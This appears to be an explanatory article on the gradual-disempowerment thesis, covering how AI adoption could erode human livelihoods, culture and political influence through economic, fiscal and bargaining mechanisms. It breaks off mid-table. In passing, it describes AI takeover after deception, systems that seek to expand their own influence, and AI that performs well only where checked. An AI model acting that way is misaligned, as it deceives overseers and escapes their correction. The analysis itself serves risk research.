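# Could advanced AI catastrophically disrupt human culture and output?

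## What would count as a catastrophic disruption of human culture and output?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do a growing share of the work people do to earn a living, inform and entertain one another, and run their institutions. Most writing about severe AI risk concerns AI that escapes human control or people who use AI as a weapon. A smaller body of work considers a less dramatic possibility, in which AI works roughly as intended and firms, governments and audiences adopt it because it is cheap and good, but people still end up with damaged livelihoods and little say over their own culture and politics.

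A catastrophic disruption would damage human-centred culture and output, meaning art, ideas, knowledge, goods and services made mainly by people, for people, or under their direction. Meeting any one of these conditions is enough. A novel that a person writes for other people meets all three. A film that AI renders to a director's plan is made under human direction, and a song that software generates unprompted for a streaming service is made for people. A data centre that machines build to run calculations nobody asked for meets none of the conditions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which set out the main version of this worry, counts beliefs, practices and values as culture, along with art and media. It also points out how human-centred the present economy is. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP, the total value of what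 a country produces in a year), and about 60% of US GDP goes to pay for human work.

### How this differs from extinction, takeover and misuse

AI could cause harm through takeover or misuse. In a takeover, an AI system with aims its makers never intended seizes a decisive advantage, perhaps after a period of deception. In misuse, a person uses AI for something like a cyberattack or a new biological weapon. Both have a culprit whom a defender could in principle find and stop. Gradual disempowerment is the thesis that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them. This process would have no culprit, since each replacement makes sense to whoever carries it out. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even perfect success at making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

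Extinction is a much narrower outcome than catastrophic disruption, because a society could lose its livelihoods and its say over the future without anybody dying. Kulveit and colleagues think that disempowerment, taken far enough, could end in extinction, but this is the most extreme outcome they describe and doesn't define the problem.

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, covers the same thesis in its own *Gradual disempowerment* and finds these scenarios hard to separate from those in which AI systems seek power for themselves. A population that already depends on AI for its income and news would presumably also be easier to take over.

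### What AI can do, and who uses it

As of December 2026, the strongest AI models excel at tasks whose results a computer can check and do worse where success takes judgment. *GPT-6 Astra*, from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, reported that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes a task. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, titled the report on their latest tests *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six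 models real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. AI is nonetheless very widely used. ChatGPT alone had 1.2 billion weekly users by early November, according to its consumer product lead, cited in ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026). Among US businesses with employees, the share using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Census Bureau figures tabulated in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

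### Three grades of outcome

Two economic measures help distinguish the outcomes. The first is the labour share, the fraction of national income that pays for human work. The rest goes to the owners of land, buildings, machines and software. The US labour share has stayed near 60% for over a century, according to figures that Kulveit and colleagues cite. Workers' total pay can rise even as their share falls. For example, if an economy's income grows from 100 to 300 while the labour share drops from 60% to 30%, workers' total pay rises from 60 to 90.

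The labour force participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It falls when people give up looking for work. The unemployment rate no longer counts those people as unemployed, so it can fall even as fewer people work. Participation also drops when a population ages or young people study for longer, so a decline alone doesn't show that AI is responsible.

A **recoverable shock** is a severe disruption after which people regain their earlier income, influence and institutions within about a generation. For example, most of the insurance offices, call centres and design studios that a city depends on might shed nearly all their staff within four years. House prices fall, the local newspaper closes, the art college cannot fill its courses, and voters throw out the government. Twenty years later, the city's people work in other trades, some of which nobody had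 predicted, for at least as much pay as before, and somebody is again reporting on council meetings. Past industrial upheavals are the obvious precedents. Many of the people who lost their jobs at fifty will never have recovered, but the shock still counts as recoverable because the definition concerns the society as a whole.

In **relative disempowerment**, people stay well off but direct a shrinking share of economic, cultural and political life. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy in which labour's share of income drifts towards zero while people live on investments, redistribution or a basic income from the state. GDP grows quickly, but more and more of the growth is unrelated to what people need or want.

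For the cultural side, they use the example of many Indigenous peoples in North America. In some ways these cultures are more vibrant than ever. Modern tools let artists make more elaborate traditional work, digital media carry cultural knowledge further, and ties between tribes have strengthened. But these cultures are marginal within the modern states around them. An artist may do some of the finest work in her tradition while the courts, the school curriculum and the films most people watch all come from somewhere else. In the AI version, human novelists and bands flourish with the best tools they have ever had, while AI systems generate most of what people read and hear and select what reaches each person.

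The comparison with Indigenous cultures fits the end state well, but not how it would come about. Indigenous cultures reached their present position through conquest and dispossession, which have no counterpart in a scenario where people adopt AI voluntarily. The comparison also fits influence better than income, because relative disempowerment assumes prosperity and many Indigenous communities are poorer than their neighbours.

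**Absolute disempowerment** means that people can no longer secure basic needs or affect what happens to them. In a country with record GDP, a family might get entertainment, company and advice for almost nothing, because machine cognition is cheap, yet struggle to afford rent and electricity because AI-run firms outbid households for land and power. Ordinary things like boiler parts might be hard to get because their suppliers have moved to more profitable customers. The family can vote, but the officials they elect cannot alter the systems that run the services, and automated policing stops protests before they form. Kulveit and colleagues describe both of the economic mechanisms in this example, the bidding war over scarce resources and the decay of supply chains that people depend on. They also liken people in such an economy to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems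 they neither understand nor influence. A person could therefore be well fed and still be absolutely disempowered.

| | Recoverable shock | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Falls sharply for many, then regains its earlier level within about a generation | Stays high or rises, but comes from capital or state payments more than from pay | Does not cover housing, food or energy, even while GDP grows |
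| Work | Participation drops, then recovers as new jobs appear | Labour share heads towards zero; human jobs survive in niches | Employers have almost no use for people |
| Cultural production | Many creators lose their living; human-made work later regains audiences and funding | People make a great deal, but AI makes most of what circulates widely | AI systems make culture mainly for one another, or to steer people |
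| Political influence | Elections and protest still change policy | Elections continue, while AI systems draft and carry out most decisions | Neither votes nor protest alter what the state does |

In the early years, an observer might not be able to tell which column a country was in. A drop in participation is consistent with all three, and under relative disempowerment the headline figures for income and growth would look excellent. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest supplementing existing measures by tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the proportion of widely consumed content that people create, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough proxy for whether people can still understand their own laws.

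Absolute disempowerment is clearly catastrophic, while a recoverable shock is not, even a painful one, because people get back what they lost. The disagreement is about the middle grade. Kulveit and colleagues regard it as an enormous loss even if living standards never fall, since humanity could no longer use its resources for ends of its own choosing. 80,000 Hours notes that some versions could look like a utopia, with happy people in a society that benevolent AI systems manage expertly, and that humanity might one day decide to cede the future to AI successors it considers worthy. The judgment seems to depend largely on whether people chose the arrangement and could still leave it. Forecasting surveys instead define catastrophe by numerical thresholds. Some of them poll superforecasters, people with a documented record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments or on forecasting platforms.

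### Depth, breadth, speed and reversibility

The scale of a disruption has four parts, which can vary independently. Depth is how much changes for each person. An illustrator who uses AI for rough sketches is affected less than one who has lost every client. Breadth is how many people, occupations, countries and areas of life the change reaches. Speed is how fast the change happens relative to how fast people and institutions can adjust. An adult can retrain in a year or two, while a school system needs more than a decade to educate a generation differently. Reversibility is whether people could regain what they lost if they tried.

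Current figures show that AI use can be widespread among firms while taking up little working time. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Some 69% of their firms used AI, and more than two thirds of the executives used it regularly, for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or under 4% of a forty-hour week. Estimates of how widespread AI use is also differ between surveys of firms and surveys of individuals. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares surveys from late 2025, in which about 18% of US firms had adopted AI and about 41% of individuals reported using generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or code) for work. The firm figure gives a five-person business the same weight as a giant one, although large firms use AI far more.

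The speed of AI adoption is also easy to misread. Willison (2026) shows in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that around 12% of US firms with 250 or more employees reported using AI in September 2025, and around 30% did by February 2026. Between those dates, the Bureau stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" and started asking about its use in any business function, so nobody can say how much of the increase was real. Under the new wording, the share still rose quickly, to about 41% by October. Across firms of all sizes, adoption ran slightly ahead of what businesses had expected. In the surveys from December to May that the U.S. Census Bureau reviewed in *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 20% and 23% of all businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and 25% were using it by the start of November.

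A claim about AI can therefore be plausible on one part of scale and weak on another. An ordinary recession is broad and fast, but it reverses. If a craft dies because its last masters found no apprentices, the loss is deep and may be permanent, but it affects few people. Relative disempowerment could be slow and almost painless, yet very hard to undo. Evidence for one part of scale also doesn't establish the others. More than a billion weekly users establish breadth, and a collapse in freelance commissions for some occupation would establish depth in one place, but neither is much evidence about reversibility. Reversibility is the hardest of the four to observe in advance, because a change that will reverse in fifteen years can look the same in its third year as one that never will.

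### The chain that a catastrophe requires

For AI to bring about a lasting catastrophe by this route, four things have to be true, each building on the ones before.

1. **AI can replace people across most roles.** Being useful to people in those roles is not enough. AI has to do the work well and cheaply enough that an employer, an audience or a government could manage without the person.
2. **Firms, governments and audiences deploy it that way.** They could instead use AI to assist work that people still produce, or keep people in some roles by law, custom or preference.
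3. **The effects outrun adjustment.** New jobs, retraining, redistribution and institutional reform all arrive too late or on too small a scale. No sudden crash is necessary, since a slow change can outrun a still slower response.
4. **The effects do not reverse.** People cannot later win back the income, skills or influence they lost, perhaps because they no longer have the leverage to demand them.

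What happens instead depends on which link fails. If the first fails, AI remains a powerful tool with limits. If only the last fails, the result is a recoverable shock. The links are not independent, because the gains in capability that would make the first one true would also strengthen the commercial case for the second. It is therefore sounder to estimate the probability of each link assuming the earlier ones hold, and then multiply, than to estimate the four separately. Someone who gives each link an 80% chance on that basis arrives at about 41% for the whole chain.

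## Why might economies and states stop serving people who are no longer needed?

People could keep every legal right they have today and still lose control of their institutions, according to Kulveit and colleagues. They argue that firms and governments serve people largely because they cannot run without human work, and that this dependence may matter even more than elections do. The argument has six steps:

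1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so for two reasons: people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and they rely on human labour and thinking.
3. If AI supplies the labour and thinking, both of these protections weaken.
4. Markets and governments already reward some conduct that harms people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
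5. Each system influences the others, so a failure in one can spread.
6. If all of them drift at once, the result is disempowerment, perhaps to the point where people cannot keep themselves alive.

Explicit control is deliberate steering, including through votes, strikes, boycotts and everyday choices about what to buy. Implicit alignment is the tendency of economies, cultures and states to serve people because they need human work and participation. Suppose a government wants to close half its schools. Voters may punish it, which is explicit control. But even a government that never faces an election would run short of nurses, engineers and taxpayers fifteen years later, which gives it a reason to keep the schools open. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate implicit alignment because nobody has ever lived without it.

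AI would weaken some forms of explicit control more than others. Strikes lose their force if AI can do the strikers' jobs, and consumers lose influence if they lose their income. But an unemployed person's vote still counts as much as anyone else's. The argument therefore needs a separate explanation of how governments could keep holding elections but stop responding to them, and much of the dispute is about whether that explanation works.

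The general worry is older than the paper. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), which Kulveit and colleagues quote, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a slow catastrophe in which machine learning makes people much better at getting whatever they can measure. For instance, a company can count complaints more easily than it can tell whether its customers are better off, so it might cut complaints by making them hard to file. Christiano also expected training to produce some systems that try to expand their own influence. In Kulveit and colleagues' version, people and institutions following ordinary incentives are enough to cause a catastrophe, even without such systems.

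### How wages steer the economy

A person in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, agricultural scientists, shippers and baristas all do their jobs, mostly out of self-interest. The customer can pay for it because somebody pays for the customer's work. Kulveit and colleagues use this example to show how the economy comes to seem helpful, since firms produce what people spend their wages on.

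Now suppose AI does the farming, shipping and serving. Coffee probably gets cheaper, but the money that used to go to workers goes to the machines' owners, and firms make what those owners want to buy. If the government taxes the owners and hands out the money, ordinary people can keep buying coffee. If it doesn't, and the owners would rather have more data centres, land and electricity go to those instead.

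People also influence the economy through their work, not just their spending. An industry that many people find repugnant has to pay more to attract staff, and its staff can walk out. With competent AI workers, it would face neither problem. AI systems might also choose a firm's suppliers, investments and recruits, making too many decisions too quickly for any human supervisor to follow.

This argument assumes that AI eventually outperforms people at nearly all cognitive work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and workers moved to other jobs. If people can still move to other jobs, they keep most of their leverage, and the argument is much weaker.

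Kulveit and colleagues name four pressures that would push firms to replace people with AI. The most familiar is competition, since a firm that insists on human approval for every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't. AI is also easier to scale up. A new specialist needs years of training, whereas a company can copy a trained model for the price of the computing power. Governance gaps also favor AI, because firms that employ people must comply with minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes that have few equivalents for software. The last pressure is anticipatory disinvestment, in which people stop learning skills they expect AI to make worthless. A student who thinks AI will soon do all translation has little reason to spend five years learning Japanese, and the resulting shortage of translators gives firms another reason to use AI.

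Governments have more power over some of these pressures than others. A legislature could close much of the tax gap between people and software, and *Position* (2026) proposes one way to do so, a tax on tokens, the small units of text that language models process. Disinvestment is harder to legislate against because it depends on expectations, and it can do damage even if the expectations are wrong. For example, if fewer people train as translators because they expect AI to replace them, there will be too few translators if AI translation disappoints.

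### What governments need from their citizens

Governments have historically needed people for money, force and administration. Workers pay much of the tax, soldiers and police officers come from the population they police, and officials interpret and apply the law. This dependence gives people some influence. A government that wants a productive workforce has to educate it, and one that orders its soldiers to fire on a crowd has to consider whether they will obey. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security services.

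AI could make states less dependent on their citizens. Tax could come from AI companies' profits, automated surveillance and weapons could replace some police and soldiers, and AI systems could draft and apply laws. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to find this attractive. AI officials would work around the clock and, if the government could control them, would not take bribes or build rival power bases. Countries that held back might also fall behind militarily and economically, so the most powerful countries could be those whose citizens have the least influence.

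*Crisis without Collapse* (2026) incorporates into a larger model economists' formal account of why rulers share wealth. An elite chooses how much to redistribute, and everyone else can accept the offer or revolt. The elite does best by giving just enough to make revolt not worthwhile. No revolt ever happens in the model, but the threat of one determines how much the elite redistributes. In a hypothetical example, a revolt has a 50% chance of winning the population 60 units of income and otherwise leaves it with nothing. Revolting is then worth 30 units on average, so the elite hands over 30. If automated policing cuts the chance of success to 5%, the elite needs to hand over only 3.

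In the same model, threats of revolt come and go, so nobody can rely on a promise that an elite makes under pressure. More hopefully, a promise can last if it is built into institutions, such as the right to vote or constitutional social rights. *Crisis without Collapse* cites a study by Aidt and Jensen which found that extensions of voting rights in Europe between 1820 and 1938 tracked signs of revolutionary threat. This suggests that people who already have the vote when AI makes revolt impractical are in a much better position than people who would still have to win it.

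Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, adds that European elites made concessions partly because strikes and riots stopped production. An elite that relies on robots has less to fear from a strike. Carvalho presents the collapse of democratic institutions that could result as a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome.

### A state that stops living on wages

A hypothetical government collects 100 units of revenue a year. At first, 60 come from taxes on wages, 5 from AI companies and 35 from everything else. Twenty years later, 10 come from taxes on wages, 70 from AI companies and 20 from everything else. In this simplified example, wage tax revenue is proportional to wages.

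| | Wages supply 60, AI companies 5 | Wages supply 10, AI companies 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra revenue if wages rise by a tenth | 6 | 1 |
| Yearly return on training that costs 3 a year and raises wages by a tenth | Gain of 3 | Loss of 2 |
| Revenue lost if half the workforce strikes for a month | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Revenue lost if AI companies move a fifth of their taxable profits abroad | 1 | 14 |
| Right to vote, parliament's power to tax, courts' power to enforce rights | In force | In force |

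If the economy no longer needed workers, a government that once made money by training them would lose money on it. A strike that would once have caused a budget problem would barely be noticed, while the possibility of an AI company leaving would become very important. The law would not have changed, so voters could still elect a party that promised free training, and parliament could still raise taxes to fund it.

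The government's fiscal reason to invest in workers depends on the total revenue from wage taxes as well as their share of all revenue. Suppose wage taxes supply 60 of a country's 100 in revenue. If AI raises revenue to 600 and wage taxes still bring in 60, their share falls to 10%, but the same training programme pays for itself as well as before. The fiscal reason to invest in workers disappears only if wage taxes also fall in absolute terms. Workers would still lose bargaining power, however, because a government can more easily withstand the loss of 60 when it has another 540.

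Pensioners today are a partial counterexample to this argument. They pay little tax on wages, but governments still spend a great deal on them because they vote. However, workers fund those pensions, and they have reason to support them because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Nobody knows whether votes alone would protect a population in which hardly anyone works.

Carvalho expects the transition to be awkward for the government, because income tax revenue would collapse just as more people claimed welfare. The government would have to make a deal with AI companies to tax profits and capital instead, which would give the companies influence over how the money is spent. Taxing AI profits would be even harder for countries that host no major AI company. A foreign AI company could put its intellectual property in a tax haven and charge its local subsidiaries for using it,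 so it would report little profit in the countries where its customers live. This weakens the common reply that governments could simply tax AI, at least outside the United States and China.

The right to vote also protects people less if others can easily change what voters want. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models a ruling elite that needs majority approval but does not know what it will want approval for next. AI makes persuasion easier, and the elite uses it to keep the public divided, because a closely split public is easier to tip either way. If two elites compete, each also has a reason to build a united majority that its rival could not win over, so polarisation might rise or fall.

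### What oil states show

Some countries, which political scientists call rentier states, already get most of their revenue from sources such as oil rather than from their citizens' work. The resource curse is the idea that oil or mineral wealth leaves a country's people poorer or less free. The intelligence curse is the same idea applied to AI. Governments and companies that earn their money from AI would stop investing in people, just as some oil governments neglect schools that do nothing for oil revenue. The effect might be worse with AI than with oil, because AI could also replace the people who run the wells, the army and the ministries.

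The evidence from oil is mixed. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, analysed data going back to 1800 and found no systematic tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that this was true only until the 1970s. Between 1940 and 1980, countries that produced at least $100 of oil per person a year became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of the oil producers, and at five times the rate of countries producing at least $500 per person.

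Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received the oil profits. Before the 1970s, a handful of international companies captured most of the profits from oil outside the West. Then governments nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts, and rulers could use the income to cut taxes and buy support. Heavy taxes on AI companies, the obvious way to support people without jobs, would put governments in a similar position. If the companies kept the profits instead, the oil evidence would be less relevant to governments, and the companies' political power would be the greater worry.

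This evidence also concerns dictatorships that fail to become democracies, so it doesn't show that established democracies decay when they find a new source of revenue. Norway was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it discovered oil, and it now has a sovereign wealth fund worth over $300,000 per citizen. A reader commenting on *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series that applies the argument to AI, objects that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways for the contrast to prove that good institutions made the difference. That objection seems right, and it applies equally to using the Congo to prove the opposite.

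Living conditions vary a lot even among dictatorships. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Oman is therefore a poor example for *Position*, which states that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Eibl and Hertog think rulers share oil money when they fear losing power, which fits the bargaining model. That explanation is not very reassuring about a future in which AI-run security forces have removed the fear.

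### Would the owners lose control too?

Some critics accept that most people could lose influence but doubt that everybody would. Even if wages vanish, people would by default own the AI systems and receive the income that used to go to workers, which they could have AI invest for them. If AI systems earned wages, competition from new copies could push their pay down to the cost of running them, so they might never save much. A government could also tax whatever they earned. People with money would still decide what the economy produces, though there might be far fewer of them.

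Defenders of the thesis reply that ownership protects people less than it seems to. Savers have to own the right assets, which is difficult when new industries are displacing old ones, and the law often stops ordinary people from investing in private companies when they are growing fastest. Property rights also depend on a government willing to enforce them. Critics answer that this is equally true today, but losing one's savings is worse for someone who lives entirely on investments than for a worker, who can still earn a living.

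An owner may also have little say over money that is nominally theirs. Britain's King, for example, does not decide how to spend the taxes that His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects. But gradual administrative change was only part of how English kings lost their power. Parliament also fought a civil war against one king, executed him, and later replaced another.

These replies give good reasons to expect many small owners to lose out, but weaker reasons to expect every owner to. A rule that keeps ordinary savers out of the best investments would normally keep AI systems out too, so its main effect is to concentrate wealth among the people it lets in. Legal changes could alter that. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers the objection that a new kind of company for AI agents, the A-corp, would speed up gradual disempowerment. Part of its answer is that the returns from automation have to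 go somewhere in any case. As long as an A-corp has a human owner, that owner has a reason to stop the AI from spending the company's assets on its own aims.

The political version of the objection is harder to answer. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. If AI systems reliably do what their owners want, these people can ask them whether current policy will leave humans powerless, and get an honest answer. They have strong reasons to care about the answer, and there are few enough of them to negotiate. It is hard to see why they would compete so fiercely that they all lost control. It therefore looks more likely that a few people will hold power than that no one will. Carvalho similarly thinks that who controls the AI's controllers has received too little attention.

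A government's AI might obey the institution, in which case the president or minister would gradually become someone who signs what the system prepares. Or it might obey the president personally, which would turn a republic into something close to a dictatorship, and other people would presumably fight that. Leaders might also knowingly accept a bad long-term bargain, taking a lifetime of wealth and power in exchange for letting AI take over afterwards. Those who refused could lose ground to those who accepted. Even if all rivals would gain from slowing down, they would still have to agree on how to divide the gain, and negotiations often fail over that.

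This shows that total human disempowerment is possible even with obedient AI, but it doesn't explain why powerful people who saw it coming would fail to change the AI's instructions. The case is more convincing if AI is somewhat unreliable, doing good work where people can check it but neglecting their interests where they can't. Then owners might get no clear warning, and competition would still push them to hand over more decisions. But critics point out that companies could set millions of AI researchers to work on fixing that unreliability, perhaps over several years.

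For most people, it might make little difference whether a few hundred humans run things or nobody does, because they would have no income or political influence either way. The distinction matters more for deciding how to respond. A small ruling group can in principle change its mind, share its wealth or lose power to a rival, but if nobody is in charge, no one can be persuaded to change course. Measures against a ruling group would look like competition law and constitutional checks.

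### Can each institution rescue the others?

Many answers to the thesis rely on an institution that the thesis also puts in doubt. When asked how people will live without wages, a critic may point to redistribution by the state. If the state doesn't need its citizens, the critic may point to democratic values. If AI-made culture erodes those values, the critic may point to consumers who can pay for something better. Defenders of the thesis call this a shell game because each answer, though reasonable by itself, assumes that some other institution still needs people.

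Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about redistribution. Paying everyone a basic income would solve the immediate economic problem, but it would leave citizens dependent on a government that no longer needed their money. A government that could cut off most of the country's income would have a powerful way to deter protest. Similarly, a government that could protect people from manipulative AI content could also decide what they read.

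The interdependence could also work in people's favour. Economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, so each could help to correct the others before any of them had drifted far. Kulveit and colleagues show that a failure could spread between them, but not that it would. Policy design also matters. For example, a government could give every citizen a stake in the stock market and let them spend only the returns. People would then receive an income without needing a new vote each year, though they would still need courts to protect their shares.

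The right policy also depends on how far automation has gone. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) therefore compares proposals for three situations, in which AI is a tool people use, replaces people in some essential tasks, or replaces them in all of those tasks. *Position* argues for passing a token tax soon, because a government might lose its reason to pass one once it no longer needs its citizens. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) treats political short-sightedness as itself part of the problem.

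Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the thesis leaves out resistance. In Jedlička's reading, the many feedback loops that Kulveit and colleagues describe all make matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe with little resistance. But people have resisted in the past. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and screenwriters went on strike over AI in 2023. The people whom AI displaces may also be well-educated professionals, who are perhaps better at organising than earlier victims of automation. Jedlička expects the outcome to vary by country too, with the European Union's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy each producing a different path from the American one.

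Resistance could slow this outcome, and some countries might avoid it altogether. But Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and the screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed them. Resistance is therefore more promising early than late. A union that negotiates while its members are hard to replace may win lasting protections, much like citizens who win the vote during a revolutionary crisis.

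### Losing rank without losing out

Even if the thesis is right about influence, people might still be better off. In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* (2025), which Kulveit and colleagues cite, Millidge uses the English landed aristocracy to show that wealth does not guarantee lasting power. Aristocrats entered the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the same history also suggests that people can lose power and live better. A duke in 1900 had less influence over England than his great-grandfather, but he could take a train to London and have an operation under anaesthetic, and many people would happily accept that trade.

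How reassuring this is depends on why the aristocrats did well. They still owned land that other people would pay to use, and the law protected them. They also lived in an economy that produced trains and medicine because other humans wanted those things too. A displaced clerk with no savings has no land to rent out, and an economy that AI systems ran mainly for their own purposes might not produce much that humans want. The aristocrats' experience is therefore a reasonable guide to a future in which people keep their property and legal protections. Carvalho also gives the less reassuring example of Japan's samurai, whose social position and traditions collapsed once conscripted peasants with rifles could defeat them.

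One critic argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, so handing decisions to well-designed AI could give them more of what they want. Similarly, a patient who lets a good surgeon operate has no reason to regret giving up control. But the patient can tell whether the operation worked and can choose another surgeon next time, while people who hand decisions to AI may not be able to do either.

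### Measuring influence

Several recent papers look for a better measure of influence than income. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a formal model of how an AI adviser can erode one person's control, compares the existing candidates. One is POWER, which Turner and colleagues defined in 2021 as roughly the best result someone could expect to achieve, averaged over many possible goals. But POWER counts luck as control. Someone guaranteed a generous income would score highly even if nothing they did made any difference, which is very close to the situation of a person in relative disempowerment.

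Another candidate measure, empowerment, is how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. A generous income would not raise it by itself. But it ignores whether the person can get anything they care about, so a prisoner with a thousand light switches could score highly.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rates human agency from 0 (none) to 1 (strong influence), and notes that a low score describes only people's agency at the time of the assessment, not whether they could recover it. Depending on AI does not by itself make a loss of agency permanent. A country that relies on AI to run its hospitals could still have staff who know how to run them without it, and an auditor could check whether such staff exist.

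*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies patterns of disempowerment in real conversations with chatbots, and distinguishes it from deferring to an AI's advice, which is often sensible. The paper also suggests that the larger problem could start before AI is fully autonomous, because people will probably first compete with other people who use AI. If people using AI win on speed or quality while their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want even though a person is nominally responsible for all of it. *Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes a separate index for human influence over culture.

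All of these measures need to start from the fact that most citizens of a democracy have very little influence today. A bare majority that wanted a particular company to switch off a particular data centre could not reliably make that happen, because the law protects the company. A large and determined majority probably could, by electing legislators who would change the law. A useful test of the thesis would therefore track, over time, how often large majorities get what they ask for and how long it takes.

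## How far could AI push human labour out of production?

Whether economies and states stop needing people depends partly on how much work AI takes over. In economists' models, people's pay can rise enormously even when AI does nearly all work, as long as they keep a few tasks that nothing else can do, but pay can collapse if AI does everything.

Most of this research uses the task model, which treats production as a set of tasks, each of which a person or a machine can do. Running a restaurant, for example, involves planning the menu, buying food, cooking, serving, cleaning and keeping the accounts. Automation means a machine takes over a task from a person. AI can change production by taking over more tasks, or by getting faster and cheaper at the tasks it already does.

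The results depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers use more of one task in place of another. More exactly, it is the percentage by which the ratio of two tasks changes when their relative price changes by 1%. With an elasticity of 0.5, if cooking gets 10% cheaper relative to serving, a restaurant uses about 5% more cooking relative to serving. Cooking then takes a smaller share of its spending, because the relative price fell by more than the relative quantity rose. With an elasticity above 1, the share would grow.

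Economists write the elasticity as σ (sigma) and combine the tasks like this:

Y = (s₁x₁^((σ−1)/σ) + s₂x₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is output, each x is the amount of one task, and each s is that task's weight. The weights add up to 1. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, so no amount of cooking makes up for having nobody to serve the food. If σ were 1 or more, an unlimited amount of one task would make total output unlimited. That seems unrealistic, so the main models of AI assume σ is below 1.

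### Why the last few tasks matter so much

Suppose people do every task at first, and σ is one half. AI then takes over a share a of the tasks and does k times as much of each, while people do the same amount as before of the rest. Output, relative to where it started, is

1 / (a/k + 1 − a)

If AI takes over 90% of tasks and does ten times as much of each, output rises about 5.3 times, or 1 / (0.09 + 0.10). Tasks that only people can do go from 10% of all spending to about 53%, because everything else has become plentiful. Faster AI helps less and less. If it does a thousand times as much of each task, output rises 9.9 times, and even infinitely fast AI could not raise output more than tenfold.

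The human-only tasks in this example are bottleneck tasks, which AI cannot do well and which limit total output no matter how cheap the other tasks become. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas gives the small-scale example of a software developer who writes code twice as fast but still has to wait for code reviews and attend meetings.

Now suppose AI takes over the last tenth as well. The limit disappears, and output rises to k times its starting level. If k is 1,000, output jumps from 9.9 times its starting level to 1,000 times. In this example, people's work is most valuable just before AI can do it, when the human-only tasks receive 99% of spending.

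The limit on output also depends on σ. With infinitely fast AI, output could rise by at most:

| Share of tasks AI takes over | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1 million times |
| 100% | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Two economists who agree that AI will do 90% of tasks could therefore disagree about whether output might triple or rise a thousandfold, and the available evidence doesn't settle the question. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) cites estimates between 0.5 and 1.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour as a whole. But that is a different quantity, because it can include firms switching tasks from people to machines. The estimates also come from economies where people still did much of the work.

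### What happens to displaced workers

The 5.3-fold rise assumes that the displaced workers do nothing. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, let them move into the tasks that remain, which changes both output and pay. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do every task people can do.) Their formula gives these results for the same example, with σ at one half:

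| Situation | Output | Share of income paid for human work | Total pay for human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| AI does 90% of tasks, 10 times as much of each; displaced workers stay idle | 5.3 | 53% | 2.8 |
| The same, but displaced workers move to the remaining tasks | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| The same, but AI does 100 times as much of each task | 53 | 53% | 28 |
| AI can do every task, 100 times as much of each | About 100 | About 1% | 1 |

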